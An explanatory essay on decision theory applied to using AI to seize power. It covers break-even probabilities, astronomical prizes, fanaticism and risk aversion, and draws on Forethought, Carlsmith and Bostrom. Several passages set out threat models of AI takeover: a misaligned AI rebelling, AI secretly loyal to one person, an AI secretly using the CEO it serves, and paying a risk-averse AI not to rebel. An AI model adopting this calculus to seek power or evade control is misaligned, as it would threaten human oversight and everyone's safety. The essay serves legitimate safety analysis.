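# Expected-value reasoning about seizing power when the prize is control of the long-term future

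## The decision to seize power, and the chance of success it requires

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Expected-value reasoning about seizing power applies it to work out when a person who could try to take control of a state, or of the whole world, would judge the attempt worth its risks. Usurpers have always faced some version of this choice. It has come up again in writing about artificial intelligence because some researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economic and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Whoever controlled such systems first might be able to take power with hardly any human help and then hold it indefinitely. A prize that large can make an attempt seem worthwhile even when it is unlikely to succeed, though that judgment may be mistaken.

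A *seizure* here means an illegitimate attempt by a person or small group to use AI to gain control of a state or the world. The *prize* is the value of a successful seizure to the person deciding whether to try.

### Who might face the choice

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, names the leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials as the most likely to attempt a coup. A president already runs the state within limits set by courts and a legislature, and an *executive coup* consists of removing all of those limits. In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was once a fairly healthy democracy and by 2020 was, in most observers' view, an authoritarian state. A general's coup is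 faster. On Davidson's account, the general has to convince the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded, because soldiers want to end up on the winning side. A tenth of the forces can be enough if the others each believe they would be resisting alone.

The head of an AI company would have almost no precedent for seizing power. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that turned its own weapons on the country it supplied. He suggests that such a firm would have needed soldiers to operate the weapons and rival suppliers to join in.

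Human helpers are an obstacle for all of these people because they want reasons, have scruples and may talk. Forethought describes three risk factors through which advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Institutions might replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey a single leader. Someone inside an AI project might build systems that are secretly loyal to them, which governments and armies then adopt without knowing this. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses human experts at strategy, cyber-attack and weapons design. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three would require AI much more advanced than any that existed then.

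What counts as success also varies, so any estimate of the chance of success has to specify the goal. The most extreme goal is a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology or other means large enough to permit complete world domination. Forethought thinks that a coup in the country leading AI development could open the way to control of the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, is more guarded in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*: no institution today makes all the important decisions, so capturing one government may still be a long way from controlling the future. A leader with a 40% chance of taking the state, and a 20% chance of then extending that control to the world, has only an 8% chance of controlling the world.

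Published probabilities need the same care. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario with commentary, reports its team's guesses, from 2% to 20%, at the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, given that the AI systems do not take over themselves. These guesses combine the chance that a chief executive tries with the chance that the attempt works, but someone deciding whether to seize power needs only the second. A 2% guess could reflect a 10% chance of trying and a 20% chance of success, or a 50% chance of trying and a 4% chance of success.

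### Expected utility and the break-even probability

Suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The *expected value* of this gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. Dollars are a poor measure of what people care about, so decision theorists replace them with *utility*, a number for how much a person values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the same weighted average with utilities in place of dollars, and the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

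For a seizure, four quantities are enough to begin with:

- W is the value to the decision-maker of a successful seizure.
- F is the value of a failed one.
- S is the value of making no attempt.
- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

An attempt yields W with probability p and F with probability 1 − p. It has the higher expected utility when

pW + (1 − p)F > S.

Collect the terms in p:

F + p(W − F) > S

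p(W − F) > S − F.

Success is better than failure, so W − F is positive, and dividing by it leaves the inequality as it stands:

p > (S − F) / (W − F).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, p*. The numerator is how much worse failing is for the leader than not trying. The denominator is how much better success is for him than failure.

If W = 1,000, F = 0 and S = 100, then p* = 100 / 1,000 = 10%. With a 5% chance of success, the attempt has an expected utility of 50, so the leader does better to abstain. With a 20% chance, its expected utility is 200, so he does better to try, even though he has an 80% chance of failing.

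The table changes one number of this example at a time. All the figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured a leader's utilities.

| Case | W | F | S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Failure means prison | 1,000 | −500 | 100 | 40% |
| Failure means death | 1,000 | −1,000 | 100 | 55% |
| Failure goes unnoticed | 1,000 | 90 | 100 | about 1% |
| Life without an attempt is already very good | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 90% |

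Harsh punishment can raise the threshold a good deal, but the increase depends on how likely failure is to be punished, because F is an average over the possible outcomes of failure. If half of failures end in prison at −500 and half pass unnoticed and leave the leader in place at 100, then F is −200 and p* is 25%, compared with 40% if prison were certain. Secrecy therefore lowers the threshold as well as improving the odds of success.

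The rich and powerful have a lot to lose, so one might expect them to be cautious, as the last row shows. But this assumes that W stays the same. The leader in the last row is cautious because his present life is worth nine tenths of the prize. A billionaire who thinks controlling the world would be a thousand times better than being a billionaire would accept a much lower chance of success.

This reasoning is slightly circular. Setting S at 100, on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 1,000, means that the leader would be indifferent between his present prospects and a one-in-ten chance at the prize, so he can't use the formula to find out how he feels about that gamble. The formula is useful because it splits one unclear judgement into parts that people can dispute separately, and anyone who accepts the parts must accept what follows from them. The utilities also account for risk aversion,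 the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff.

### What the formula leaves out

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the related problem of when an AI system would find it rational to seek power that its makers never meant it to have. His earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), sets out five factors. Four match the letters above: "satisfaction" with the best alternative is S, "ambition" for the end state is W, aversion to failed attempts is F, and the estimated chance of success is p. The fifth, "inhibition", which has no letter, is the agent's dislike of what it would have to do along the way.

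Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system and puts her chances of success at 50-50. Success would give her about $10 million and a life on the run under another name, and she would have to lie and steal to get there. Under the formula, she should go ahead if she values her present life less than the midpoint between the values she places on success and failure. Many people in her position would still refuse because they are unwilling to steal.

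The arithmetic can account for part of this. Suppose that the lies and violence of a seizure would reduce the utility of the leader in the running example by 100 units, whether or not the plan works. W falls to 900, F falls to −100, and p* doubles to 20%. With a reduction of 500, p* reaches 60%, and with a reduction of 900, even a seizure certain to succeed would only break even. But a flat refusal to kill rules out the option before anyone computes an average, and no finite number can represent it.

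The formula also assumes that the agent is already comparing the two options, whereas Carlsmith requires that the agent consider the plan at all and be steady enough to carry it through. Most executives have presumably never considered a coup, much as most employees have never considered embezzlement. Forethought makes the related point that many people may be opportunists, who would act only if they happened to find themselves within easy reach of power. If that is right, a rise in p can both lift it over the threshold and prompt someone to consider seizing power in the first place.

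The world gained by seizing power may also be much worse than the one imagined. Carlsmith gives the example of a flourishing kingdom that one could take only by nuking it. W has to be the value of the world the seizure would actually leave behind, taking into account who else would have a claim on it.

The five factors apply to human beings as well as machines, and so does the requirement that the agent consider the plan and stick to it. Carlsmith uses examples from human life throughout. But the argument for expecting the factors to favour a takeover applies much less well to humans. As he reconstructs it, the classic argument about AI assumes a system so powerful that it could take over easily and by many routes. With p close to 1, failure hardly matters, and with many routes available, the system can find one that violates none of its inhibitions. Even a slight preference for W over S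 is then enough to favour a takeover. None of this holds for a human leader with a one-in-five chance of success. He also risks his life and perhaps his family, and his motives were not chosen by a developer.

The human case is easier to make in one respect, because many people simply like being in charge. Carlsmith mostly sets aside AI systems that want power for its own sake, since the usual argument is that AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals.

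A human who uses AI to seize power faces a risk that the AI in Carlsmith's framework does not, because the AI he relies on may have plans of its own. AI Futures Project observes that a takeover by a chief executive with loyal AI looks the same from outside as one in which the AI is using him and will later turn on him. He may not be able to tell the difference either. His probability of success, p, therefore has to include the chance that the AI keeps obeying him after it wins him power.

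### Whose values count

W, F and S are the decision-maker's own valuations. Other people's suffering counts only as far as he cares about it, so an attempt can be rational in this sense and still be monstrous. Two leaders with the same technology, enemies and odds can also face different thresholds, because they may value the outcomes differently.

Suppose the leader in the running example is selfish and his threshold p* is 10%. An altruist in his position might think the future will go nearly as well without him. If S is 800, his threshold is 80%. Another altruist might be convinced that the future will be dreadful unless he intervenes. For him S is 20 and p* is 2%, so he will take risks that the selfish leader would not. A third might believe that no one should rule alone, so that success is worse than abstaining. W is then below S, and no probability of success is high enough to justify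 the attempt. Whether altruism restrains a leader therefore depends largely on how bad he expects the future to be without him.

Real motives are likely to be mixed. The chief executive in AI Futures Project's scenario wants cures for cancer and a grand future for humanity, but he also enjoys control. When the government threatens to push him aside, both motives give him a reason to hold on to power. Such a leader could sincerely use humanity's welfare as the value in the formula and still get the answer he wanted out of vanity.

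In its strongest form, the argument is that transformative AI may give whoever controls it lasting command of a state or the world, and with it a say over the long-term future that no earlier ruler had. Even if failure means prison or death, the leader risks only the rest of one life, which is small by comparison. As W grows while S and F stay fixed, p* falls towards zero. A leader who values the prize in proportion to its size should therefore try to seize power whenever his chance of success exceeds p*, even if he expects to fail and be ruined.

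## What an astronomically large prize does to the calculation

The largest estimates of the prize come from astronomy. If people, or machines working for them, spread beyond the solar system, whoever ruled the Earth when they set out might keep some control over everything that followed. Writers on the long-term future use the term *cosmic endowment* for the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use, and Bostrom has tried to estimate its size.

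### How large the prize could be

In *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a technologically mature civilisation that sends out self-copying probes at 50% to 99% of the speed of light. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, the probes could reach only a limited number of stars before the rest moved permanently out of range. In a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo (2022) gives Bostrom's range as 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars.

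The number of people who could live there depends on how they live. Suppose that a tenth of 10^20 stars have a habitable planet, and that each planet holds a billion people for a billion years, with lives of a century. Each planet then supports 10^16 lives, and together they support 10^35. Bostrom thinks this estimate is far too low because such a civilisation could also build habitats in space and run minds on computers. He imagines solar collectors around every star, powering computers that work close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of a reading group on the book, puts the total at about 10^85 computational operations or more. Simulating a century of human life takes roughly 10^27 operations, so that is enough for 10^58 lives.

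The estimate assumes that human minds can run as software and that no alien civilisation has reached the stars first. One commenter on Bostrom's passage notes that expanding aliens could leave humanity with a much smaller share. Another doubts that a human life is the right unit, because digital minds might be immortal, easy to copy or hard to tell apart as individuals. Bostrom's figure could also be too low, since he leaves out more efficient kinds of computing and the option of waiting for the universe to cool.

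The figure of 10^58 is the number of lives the resources would permit if somebody used them. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated that we should expect about 10^30. Even under extremely pessimistic assumptions about space settlement, the estimate was still about 10^28. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises calculations of the value of preventing a catastrophe for ignoring background risk, the danger from all other threats. A successful usurper would face background risk too. If his regime had a 1% chance of collapsing in each century, it would last 10,000 years on average, far short of the billions of years in Bostrom's calculations.

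Control of the Earth would also have to lead to control of the stars. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's view that a *singleton*, a power with no opponents and no internal conflict, could achieve this with only present human intelligence, as long as it is patient and careful about existential risks. A dictator might not be patient or careful.

### When only the prize grows

Suppose a leader values the endowment under his own control at W = 10^50, and that S and F keep their values from the running example, 100 and 0. Then

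p* = 100 / 10^50 = 10^−48.

This threshold is roughly the chance of tossing 160 heads in a row. A smaller estimate of the future's size doesn't change the conclusion much, because even with W = 10^30 the threshold is only 10^−28. On these numbers, nearly everyone, including a night guard at a data centre, ought to try to take over the world.

The calculation goes wrong by raising W, the value of a successful coup, without also raising S, the value of not attempting one, and F, the value of a failed attempt. Other people may settle the stars even if the leader never attempts a coup, so if he cares about the lives the stars could support, those lives count towards S. They also count towards F, since a failed coup would probably not end civilisation.

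Suppose, then, that the size of the future multiplies all three values by the same factor k:

p* = (kS − kF) / (kW − kF) = (S − F) / (W − F).

The factor k cancels out of the threshold. If k is 10^50, the leader in the running example has W = 10^53, S = 10^52 and F = 0, and his threshold is still 10%. A vast future lowers the threshold only if the leader values it far more under his own control than under anyone else's.

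An altruist can therefore ignore the number of stars and compare fractions of the best achievable future. Suppose he rates the future at 1.0 under his own control, 0.6 if he shares power with others, and 0.5 after a failed attempt. His threshold probability of success is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.5) = 20%. The table varies these invented figures.

| What the altruist believes | Own control | Shared future | After a failed attempt | p* |
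|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Failure does almost no harm | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.59 | about 2.4% |
| Failure does great harm | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 43% |
| He would rule only slightly better | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| He would rule no better | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100% |

The second row may be the most worrying, because the leader in it rates his own rule no higher than the leader in the first row does. He just thinks a failed attempt would leave the world almost as it was. A leader planning in secret could easily persuade himself of that, and it cuts his threshold to about an eighth.

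Astronomical stakes do change the calculation for a leader with mixed motives, because they outweigh his concern for himself. Take the leader from the previous section for whom failure means death. His personal stakes are W = 1,000, F = −1,000 and S = 100, and his threshold is 55%. Now suppose he also cares about the future, in the proportions of the altruist's starting case, and let V be what the best achievable future is worth to him. If V is 1,000, his threshold falls to 48%. If V is 100,000, it falls to about 21%, and as V grows further it approaches the altruist's 20%, so the prospect of execution no longer deters him. A leader who expects failure to pass unnoticed becomes more cautious instead. His threshold rises from about 1% towards 20%, because he now counts the harm that a failed attempt would do to everyone else.

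An egoist who wants to rule as many galaxies as possible and never tires of adding another could have a threshold of 10^−48. So could someone convinced that the whole endowment will go to waste unless he wins, though it is hard to see how anyone could be sure enough of that. If he admits a 1% chance that other people would use the endowment as well as he would, and thinks a failed attempt would destroy that chance, then S is 1% of W, F is zero and his threshold is 1%, which is 46 orders of magnitude higher than 10^−48. If he thinks a failed attempt would only cut other people's chance to 0.9%, his threshold is about 0.1%.

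### Averages that hardly anyone receives

Some people would object to the 10^−48 calculation even if W, S and F were right, because they doubt that an average is a good guide when almost all of it comes from rare successes. The oldest puzzle of this kind is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if the first toss is heads, and the payout doubles with each additional toss needed. The first possibility adds ½ × $2 = $1 to the expected value, the second adds ¼ × $4 = $1, and every later one adds another dollar, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who went by expected dollars would pay any price to play, although the game pays $4 or less three times out of four.

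No real casino could pay out without limit, and a limit changes the result drastically. Even if the bank held 10^58 dollars, the expected value of the game would be only about $194. Raising the limit adds little because each time the payoff doubles, its probability halves. The formula for a seizure lacks this safeguard, since it allows W to grow while p stays fixed.

In a second puzzle, a gambler has a 51% chance of doubling his stake and a 49% chance of losing it. If he stakes everything he has each time, one round multiplies the expected value of his money by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and ten rounds multiply it by 1.02^10, or about 1.22. But he has only a 0.51^10, or about 0.12%, chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 times his original stake, and if he loses any round he ends with nothing.

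In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin discusses this strategy because Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended it. She compares it with the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on each of a long series of bets. For the 51% bet, the Kelly stake is 2% each time. A gambler who follows the rule wins less on average than one who stakes everything, but almost certainly has more money after many rounds. Constantin sees the disagreement as being about whether extremely improbable outcomes should be able to dominate a decision.

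An open seizure doesn't fit the Kelly rule well, because the leader can't stake 2% of his liberty and try again a hundred times. If it comes in stages, it resembles the other gambler's strategy. A leader who takes control of his company, stakes that on taking the state, and then stakes the state on taking the world has only a 13% chance of completing all three steps if his chance at each is 51%.

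### Tiny chances of enormous value

Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) takes this reasoning to an extreme. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But unless Pascal gives the promise a probability of exactly zero, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A would-be ruler could talk himself into a hopeless plot in the same way, by imagining ever larger empires until the plot looked worthwhile.

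Philosophers call the willingness to accept such offers *fanaticism*. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest value a person could have for certain, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into an exotic form of computing that has a minute chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. Expected value favours the research even if the chance is 1 in 10^100.

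Most people find that absurd. Wilkinson defends it, and he credits one of his arguments to Nicholas Beckstead. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives is surely better than saving one life for certain. A very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better again, and so on. If each step multiplies the chance by 0.999999, the chance falls below 10^−48 after about 110 million steps. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is *transitive*, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then the last gamble is better than the certain rescue.

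Beckstead and Teruji Thomas turned this sequence into a trilemma. One can accept the final gamble, which they call being reckless. One can refuse some step along the way, which they call being timid. Timidity means that at some point no increase in the prize, however great, makes up for a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it. Or one can give up transitivity, and with it a consistent ranking of the options. Wilkinson admits that many readers will find timidity easy to accept, so he adds further objections to it. He argues that people who reject fanaticism must either drop the principle that multiplying every outcome by the same number leaves a ranking unchanged, or let their rankings depend on absurdly small differences in probability. He also argues that their choices will depend on distant events they cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. An upper limit on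 utility, for instance, would stop the mugger, but if the limit applies to the value of the whole world, a further gain counts for less the more good the past already contains.

Others propose ignoring very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon wanted a fixed cut-off. The philosopher Nick Smith has argued that nobody can measure probabilities exactly, so any usable rule must tolerate a small error and let people treat a tiny enough chance as zero. Wilkinson replies that Smith's rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore chances below some number ε, then by the same tolerance they may ignore chances below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually chances of any size.

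Bradley Monton argues for discounting tiny probabilities because people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-trillion chance to succeed. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life but thinks it weaker in ethics, because a great many people make moral choices, and if they all accept long shots, some will succeed. This reply suits charitable donations better than coups, because the good done by many donors adds up, while only one person could rule the world. If a hundred altruists each made an independent attempt to seize power with a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one attempt worked. The world would end up with at most one ruler and the damage from at least 99 failed coups.

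According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, an account of a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, opposing fanaticism conflicts with extremely plausible principles, but it doesn't follow that people must be fanatics. Tarsney favours a position between the two camps, *permissivism*, on which a person may have no settled preference between the long shot and the safe option, so reason neither requires nor forbids the gamble. A leader could then decline a plot with a one-in-a-billion chance of success without having to explain what was wrong with the expected-value calculation. But permissivism would be less help to anyone trying to dissuade him, because it also permits the plot.

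### Infinite prizes

The formula stops working if the prize, W, is infinite. An attempt with a 1% chance of success then has infinite expected utility, and so does an attempt with a 99% chance, so the calculation rates them equally. If there is any chance somebody else would deliver the same infinite prize, S is infinite too, and the leader is comparing infinity with infinity. If failure might bring infinite suffering, the expected utility of an attempt is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Bostrom raises a related problem in "Infinite Ethics". The universe may already contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many sad ones, in which case nothing finite that anyone does will change either total.

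Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that none of this arises in practice, because any decision can affect only a finite amount of value. The speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit how much matter anyone can reach, and the eventual decay of matter limits how long anyone can use it. Physics also limits how much information a region can hold, so the reachable universe has only a finite number of possible states. If a person ranks all of them, the best can be only a finite number of steps above the worst. The brains or computers that assign the values are also physical, so they can represent only finitely many numbers.

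Sandberg and Manheim argue that finite numbers can represent even a preference that seems to require infinite value, such as valuing a human life above any quantity of fruit. Suppose someone would always choose one banana over any number of blueberries, and that the reachable universe has room for at most M blueberries. If each blueberry has a value of 1 and each banana a value of M + 1, one banana is worth more than all the blueberries that could exist there.

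The same physical limits rule out estimates of the prize that simply extrapolate economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size after 100,000 years. Humanity could settle at most the Milky Way in that time, and Sandberg and Manheim calculated that even under wildly generous assumptions about productivity, growth would average less than 1% a year.

Sandberg and Manheim concede that their physics might be wrong. Any chance of that, however slight, brings an infinite expected value back into the calculation for someone who weighs every possibility by its probability. Even a finite limit can leave very long shots worth taking. If the limit is 10^50, a leader for whom only W grows still gets a threshold of 10^−48. Sandberg and Manheim suggest ignoring a chance if no evidence the universe could contain would ever convince the person that the event had happened.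 But the chances this excludes are vastly smaller than 10^−48, so it doesn't rule out these long shots.

### How small the chance of seizing power is

These puzzles concern probabilities like one in a trillion, or far less. AI Futures Project's guesses of 2% to 20% imply far better odds for a chief executive. The chance that he tries and succeeds can't be higher than the chance that he would succeed if he tried, so a guess of 2% implies a success rate of at least 2%. The guesses leave out the possibility that the AI systems take over for themselves, but even if that happened half the time, the success rate would still have to be at least 1%. The guesses could be badly wrong, but they are dozens of orders of magnitude above 10^−48.

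Opponents of fanaticism have no particular reason to ignore a 1% chance. People routinely insure their houses against less likely events. Wilkinson calls 1% "not so low", and cites research in which people treated a 1% risk of permanent harm from an operation as no risk at all. He considers this foolish.

People without special access to AI systems have only a very small chance of seizing power. The night guard's chance of taking over the world may be one in a billion or one in a quadrillion, and he can't tell which. If he takes the 10^−48 threshold seriously, he needs either a reason to discount such small chances or, more simply, a better estimate of S.

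Small probabilities can also arise when the prize depends on what happens long after the seizure of power. Suppose a leader has a 20% chance of taking the state, then a 10% chance of extending his rule to the world, and then a 1% chance that it lasts long enough to shape the settlement of other galaxies. His chance of the astronomical prize is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Using 20% for p and 10^58 lives for W would overstate his prospects a thousandfold. Some people may feel uneasy about relying on a 1 in 5,000 chance, especially when the last factor is almost pure guesswork, but few proposals for ignoring tiny probabilities clearly cover it.

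For a leader with a real chance of taking power, most of the dispute is about ordinary probabilities. He can reject fanaticism completely and still find a one-in-five gamble worth taking, or accept it and decide not to try because he thinks the future would go nearly as well under someone else's control or that a failed attempt would seriously damage it.

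## Risk aversion and limits on utility

A gamble with a one-in-five chance of ruling the world is unattractive to someone who would be only slightly happier as ruler than he is now. A man with $100 billion can already buy nearly everything that is for sale. A fortune ten quintillion times as large might add little to his life, while losing the one he has would hurt badly. Economists express this with a *utility function* u(w), which assigns a utility to each level of wealth w. In the formula for p*, S is then the utility of the leader's present wealth, and W and F are the utilities of his wealth after success and after failure.

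### Three kinds of curve

A utility function is *linear* if each additional dollar adds as much utility as the last, and *concave* if each additional dollar adds less. Concavity produces risk aversion. Suppose a woman has no money and her utility is the square root of her wealth. She can have either $40 for certain or a coin toss for $100 or nothing. The $40 has a utility of about 6.3. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she takes the $40, even though the toss pays $50 on average.

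Economists often use three concave utility functions. The first is *logarithmic utility*, u(w) = log w, which rises by the same amount each time wealth is multiplied by ten. Going from $1,000 to $10,000 adds as much utility as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule in effect maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth.

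The second form is *constant relative risk aversion*:

u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

γ (gamma) measures how risk-averse the person is. Each time her wealth doubles, the utility of one more dollar falls to 1/2^γ of what it was, which is half if γ is 1 and a quarter if γ is 2. When γ is 0, utility is linear. When γ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. When γ is 2, the formula reduces to u = −1/w. Utility is then negative, which doesn't matter because only differences in utility affect a choice. Utility has a ceiling only if γ is greater than 1. For example, −1/w approaches zero as wealth grows but never reaches it.

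The third is *constant absolute risk aversion*, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), which always has a ceiling, here at 1. α (alpha) sets how fast the curve flattens. If α is 0.01, every extra $69 of wealth halves the utility of one more dollar. Someone with this function makes the same decision about a $100 bet whether she has $1,000 or $1 million. Someone with constant relative risk aversion instead makes the same decision about a bet of 10% of her wealth, however much she has.

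### A leader with $100 billion

Suppose a leader is worth $10^11. A failed seizure would leave him with the equivalent of $10^6, and a successful one with the equivalent of $10^30. These invented amounts represent everything he cares about, including his liberty and reputation. The world's total wealth today is less than $10^15, so almost all of the prize is what a future civilisation might build.

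If his utility is linear,

p* = (10^11 − 10^6) / (10^30 − 10^6), or about 10^−19.

If it is logarithmic, each amount becomes its number of zeros:

p* = (11 − 6) / (30 − 6) = 5/24, or about 21%.

If his relative risk aversion is 2, then S = −10^−11, F = −10^−6 and W = −10^−30:

p* = (10^−6 − 10^−11) / (10^−6 − 10^−30), or about 99.999%.

The table adds some values in between.

| Utility function | Ceiling | p* |
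|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | No | 10^−19 |
| γ = 0.5 | No | 3 × 10^−10 |
| γ = 0.9 | No | 0.9% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | No | 21% |
| γ = 1.1 | Yes | 69% |
| γ = 2 | Yes | 99.999% |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 | Yes | Indistinguishable from 100% |

At the same odds, a person could be anything from recklessly eager to completely unwilling to seize power, depending on the shape of their utility curve, which nobody has measured. The minimum probability of success they would require is most sensitive to relative risk aversion (γ) near γ = 1, where raising γ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises that minimum from under 1% to 69%.

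With γ = 2, the size of the prize has almost no effect on p*. The utility of $10^30 is already so close to the ceiling that raising the prize to $10^300 would leave p* at 99.999%. p* depends instead on how much he would lose by failing. If failure cost him half his fortune rather than nearly all of it, p* would be 50%, and if it cost him 1%, p* would be 1%. Even a very risk-averse leader therefore has little reason to hold back if he expects a failed attempt to go unnoticed.

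With logarithmic utility, the size of the prize has some effect on the threshold p*. If success brought only the world's present wealth, taken as $10^15, p* would be 5/9, or 56%. The cosmic prize lowers it to 21%, and lowering it to 1% would take a prize of $10^506. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so in practice the threshold has a lower bound even though logarithmic utility is unbounded.

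### How risk-averse people are

In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies. The studies all used the consumption Euler equation, which relates people's choice between spending now and spending later to the returns they could earn by saving. Researchers tend to publish the larger estimates. After correcting for this bias, Elminejad and colleagues put the average γ at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that economists building models usually assume more risk aversion than the estimates support.

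For the leader with $100 billion, the threshold is 21% if γ is 1 and at least 99.999% if γ is anywhere from 2 to 7. So the averages alone don't determine whether he would accept a one-in-four chance of success or refuse anything short of near certainty.

Applying estimates of γ from household saving to the leader also takes them far outside the range in which anyone could have measured them. Saving decisions involve ordinary changes in spending, and few households spend ten times as much one year as the year before. The leader's positions after failure and after success differ by a factor of 10^24, or 24 successive tenfold increases. A γ that fits household saving might hold over that whole range, but there are no data to test whether it does.

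Such extrapolation can go badly wrong when it starts from small-stakes choices. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss in which she lost $100 or won $110, however rich she was. That seems a normal amount of caution. But if she has constant absolute risk aversion, her α must be at least about 0.0009, and she would also refuse a coin toss in which she lost $1,000 or won any amount, even the whole world. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind for concave utility functions. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet whatever the prize, so a single utility curve probably can't describe how people treat both small and enormous gambles.

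Averages may also be a poor guide to the few people who could attempt a seizure, because even if 99 out of a hundred of them are cautious, the other one is still a danger. Most people are at least moderately risk-averse, according to *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, a series of reports on how much risk AI agents should take for their users, but individuals differ considerably. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (2019), a meta-analysis that included 97 studies of gambles over gains with 90,723 participants, found a weak tendency for people with higher cognitive ability to be less risk-averse. The way people reach the top probably matters more. Founders of technology companies have often risked years of work on ventures that were likely to fail, and the ones who now run large companies are those whose gambles succeeded.

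### Bostrom on human and machine decision-makers

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to take over the world. He thinks several things might hold back a human organisation, the first being how people value resources. He argues that their preferences rarely fit an "unbounded aggregative utility function", which adds up the value of every unit of resources and has no upper limit. A person typically won't stake everything she owns on an even chance of doubling it, and a state typically won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large.

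Bostrom's examples show that utility is concave but not how concave. Both are fair bets, meaning that the average result equals what the gambler already has, and even the slightest concavity is enough to make someone refuse a fair bet. Seizing power for an astronomical prize is a much more favourable bet in resources, so someone would need a much more concave utility function to refuse it. Suppose a state has logarithmic utility in territory and would keep a hundredth of its land after a defeat. It would need a 67% chance of victory to gamble on a tenfold expansion, but only a 20% chance if victory would multiply its territory by 10^8.

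Bostrom adds restraints that don't depend on the shape of the utility curve. People may *satisfice*, meaning they stop looking for improvements once an outcome is good enough, or they may refuse certain acts whatever the consequences. They often seem to play a social role rather than maximise anything. They are also uncertain what a takeover would bring, since even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. Bostrom thinks this uncertainty makes people hesitate over an act that is irreversible, unprecedented and contrary to accepted norms.

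A machine might have none of these restraints. By design or as an unintended result of training, it could have a goal for which the billionth unit of resources counts as much as the first. It would then be willing to try to take control of the world even if it would probably fail. A superintelligent machine might also foresee the results of a takeover more clearly, which would give it less reason to hesitate.

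Bostrom compares a human organisation with an AI system that acts for itself. A human leader who uses AI to seize power falls somewhere between the two. He keeps his human preferences, including any aversion to risk, but an AI adviser could remove much of his uncertainty about what would follow. It could also do work that he would otherwise have to entrust to people with scruples. His restraint would then depend more on his risk aversion.

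### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes giving machines the restraint that Bostrom thought they might lack. It considers a *misaligned* AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The AI can rebel, or cooperate for payment and spend the money on its own goals. If its utility is linear in resources and a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Forethought therefore suggests training AI systems to have constant absolute risk aversion.

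In its main example α is 0.01. Failure leaves the AI with nothing, and success brings it an arbitrarily large fortune, whose utility is practically 1. The AI thinks that if it cooperates there is only a 51% chance that people will pay it the promised sum, x, and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. It prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51 = 1/51

x > 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18.

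An offer of $394 is therefore enough for the AI to prefer a 51% chance of receiving it to a 50% chance of gaining everything. The $394 is the present value of all the AI's future wages, which Forethought calculates to be about 10 cents a day.

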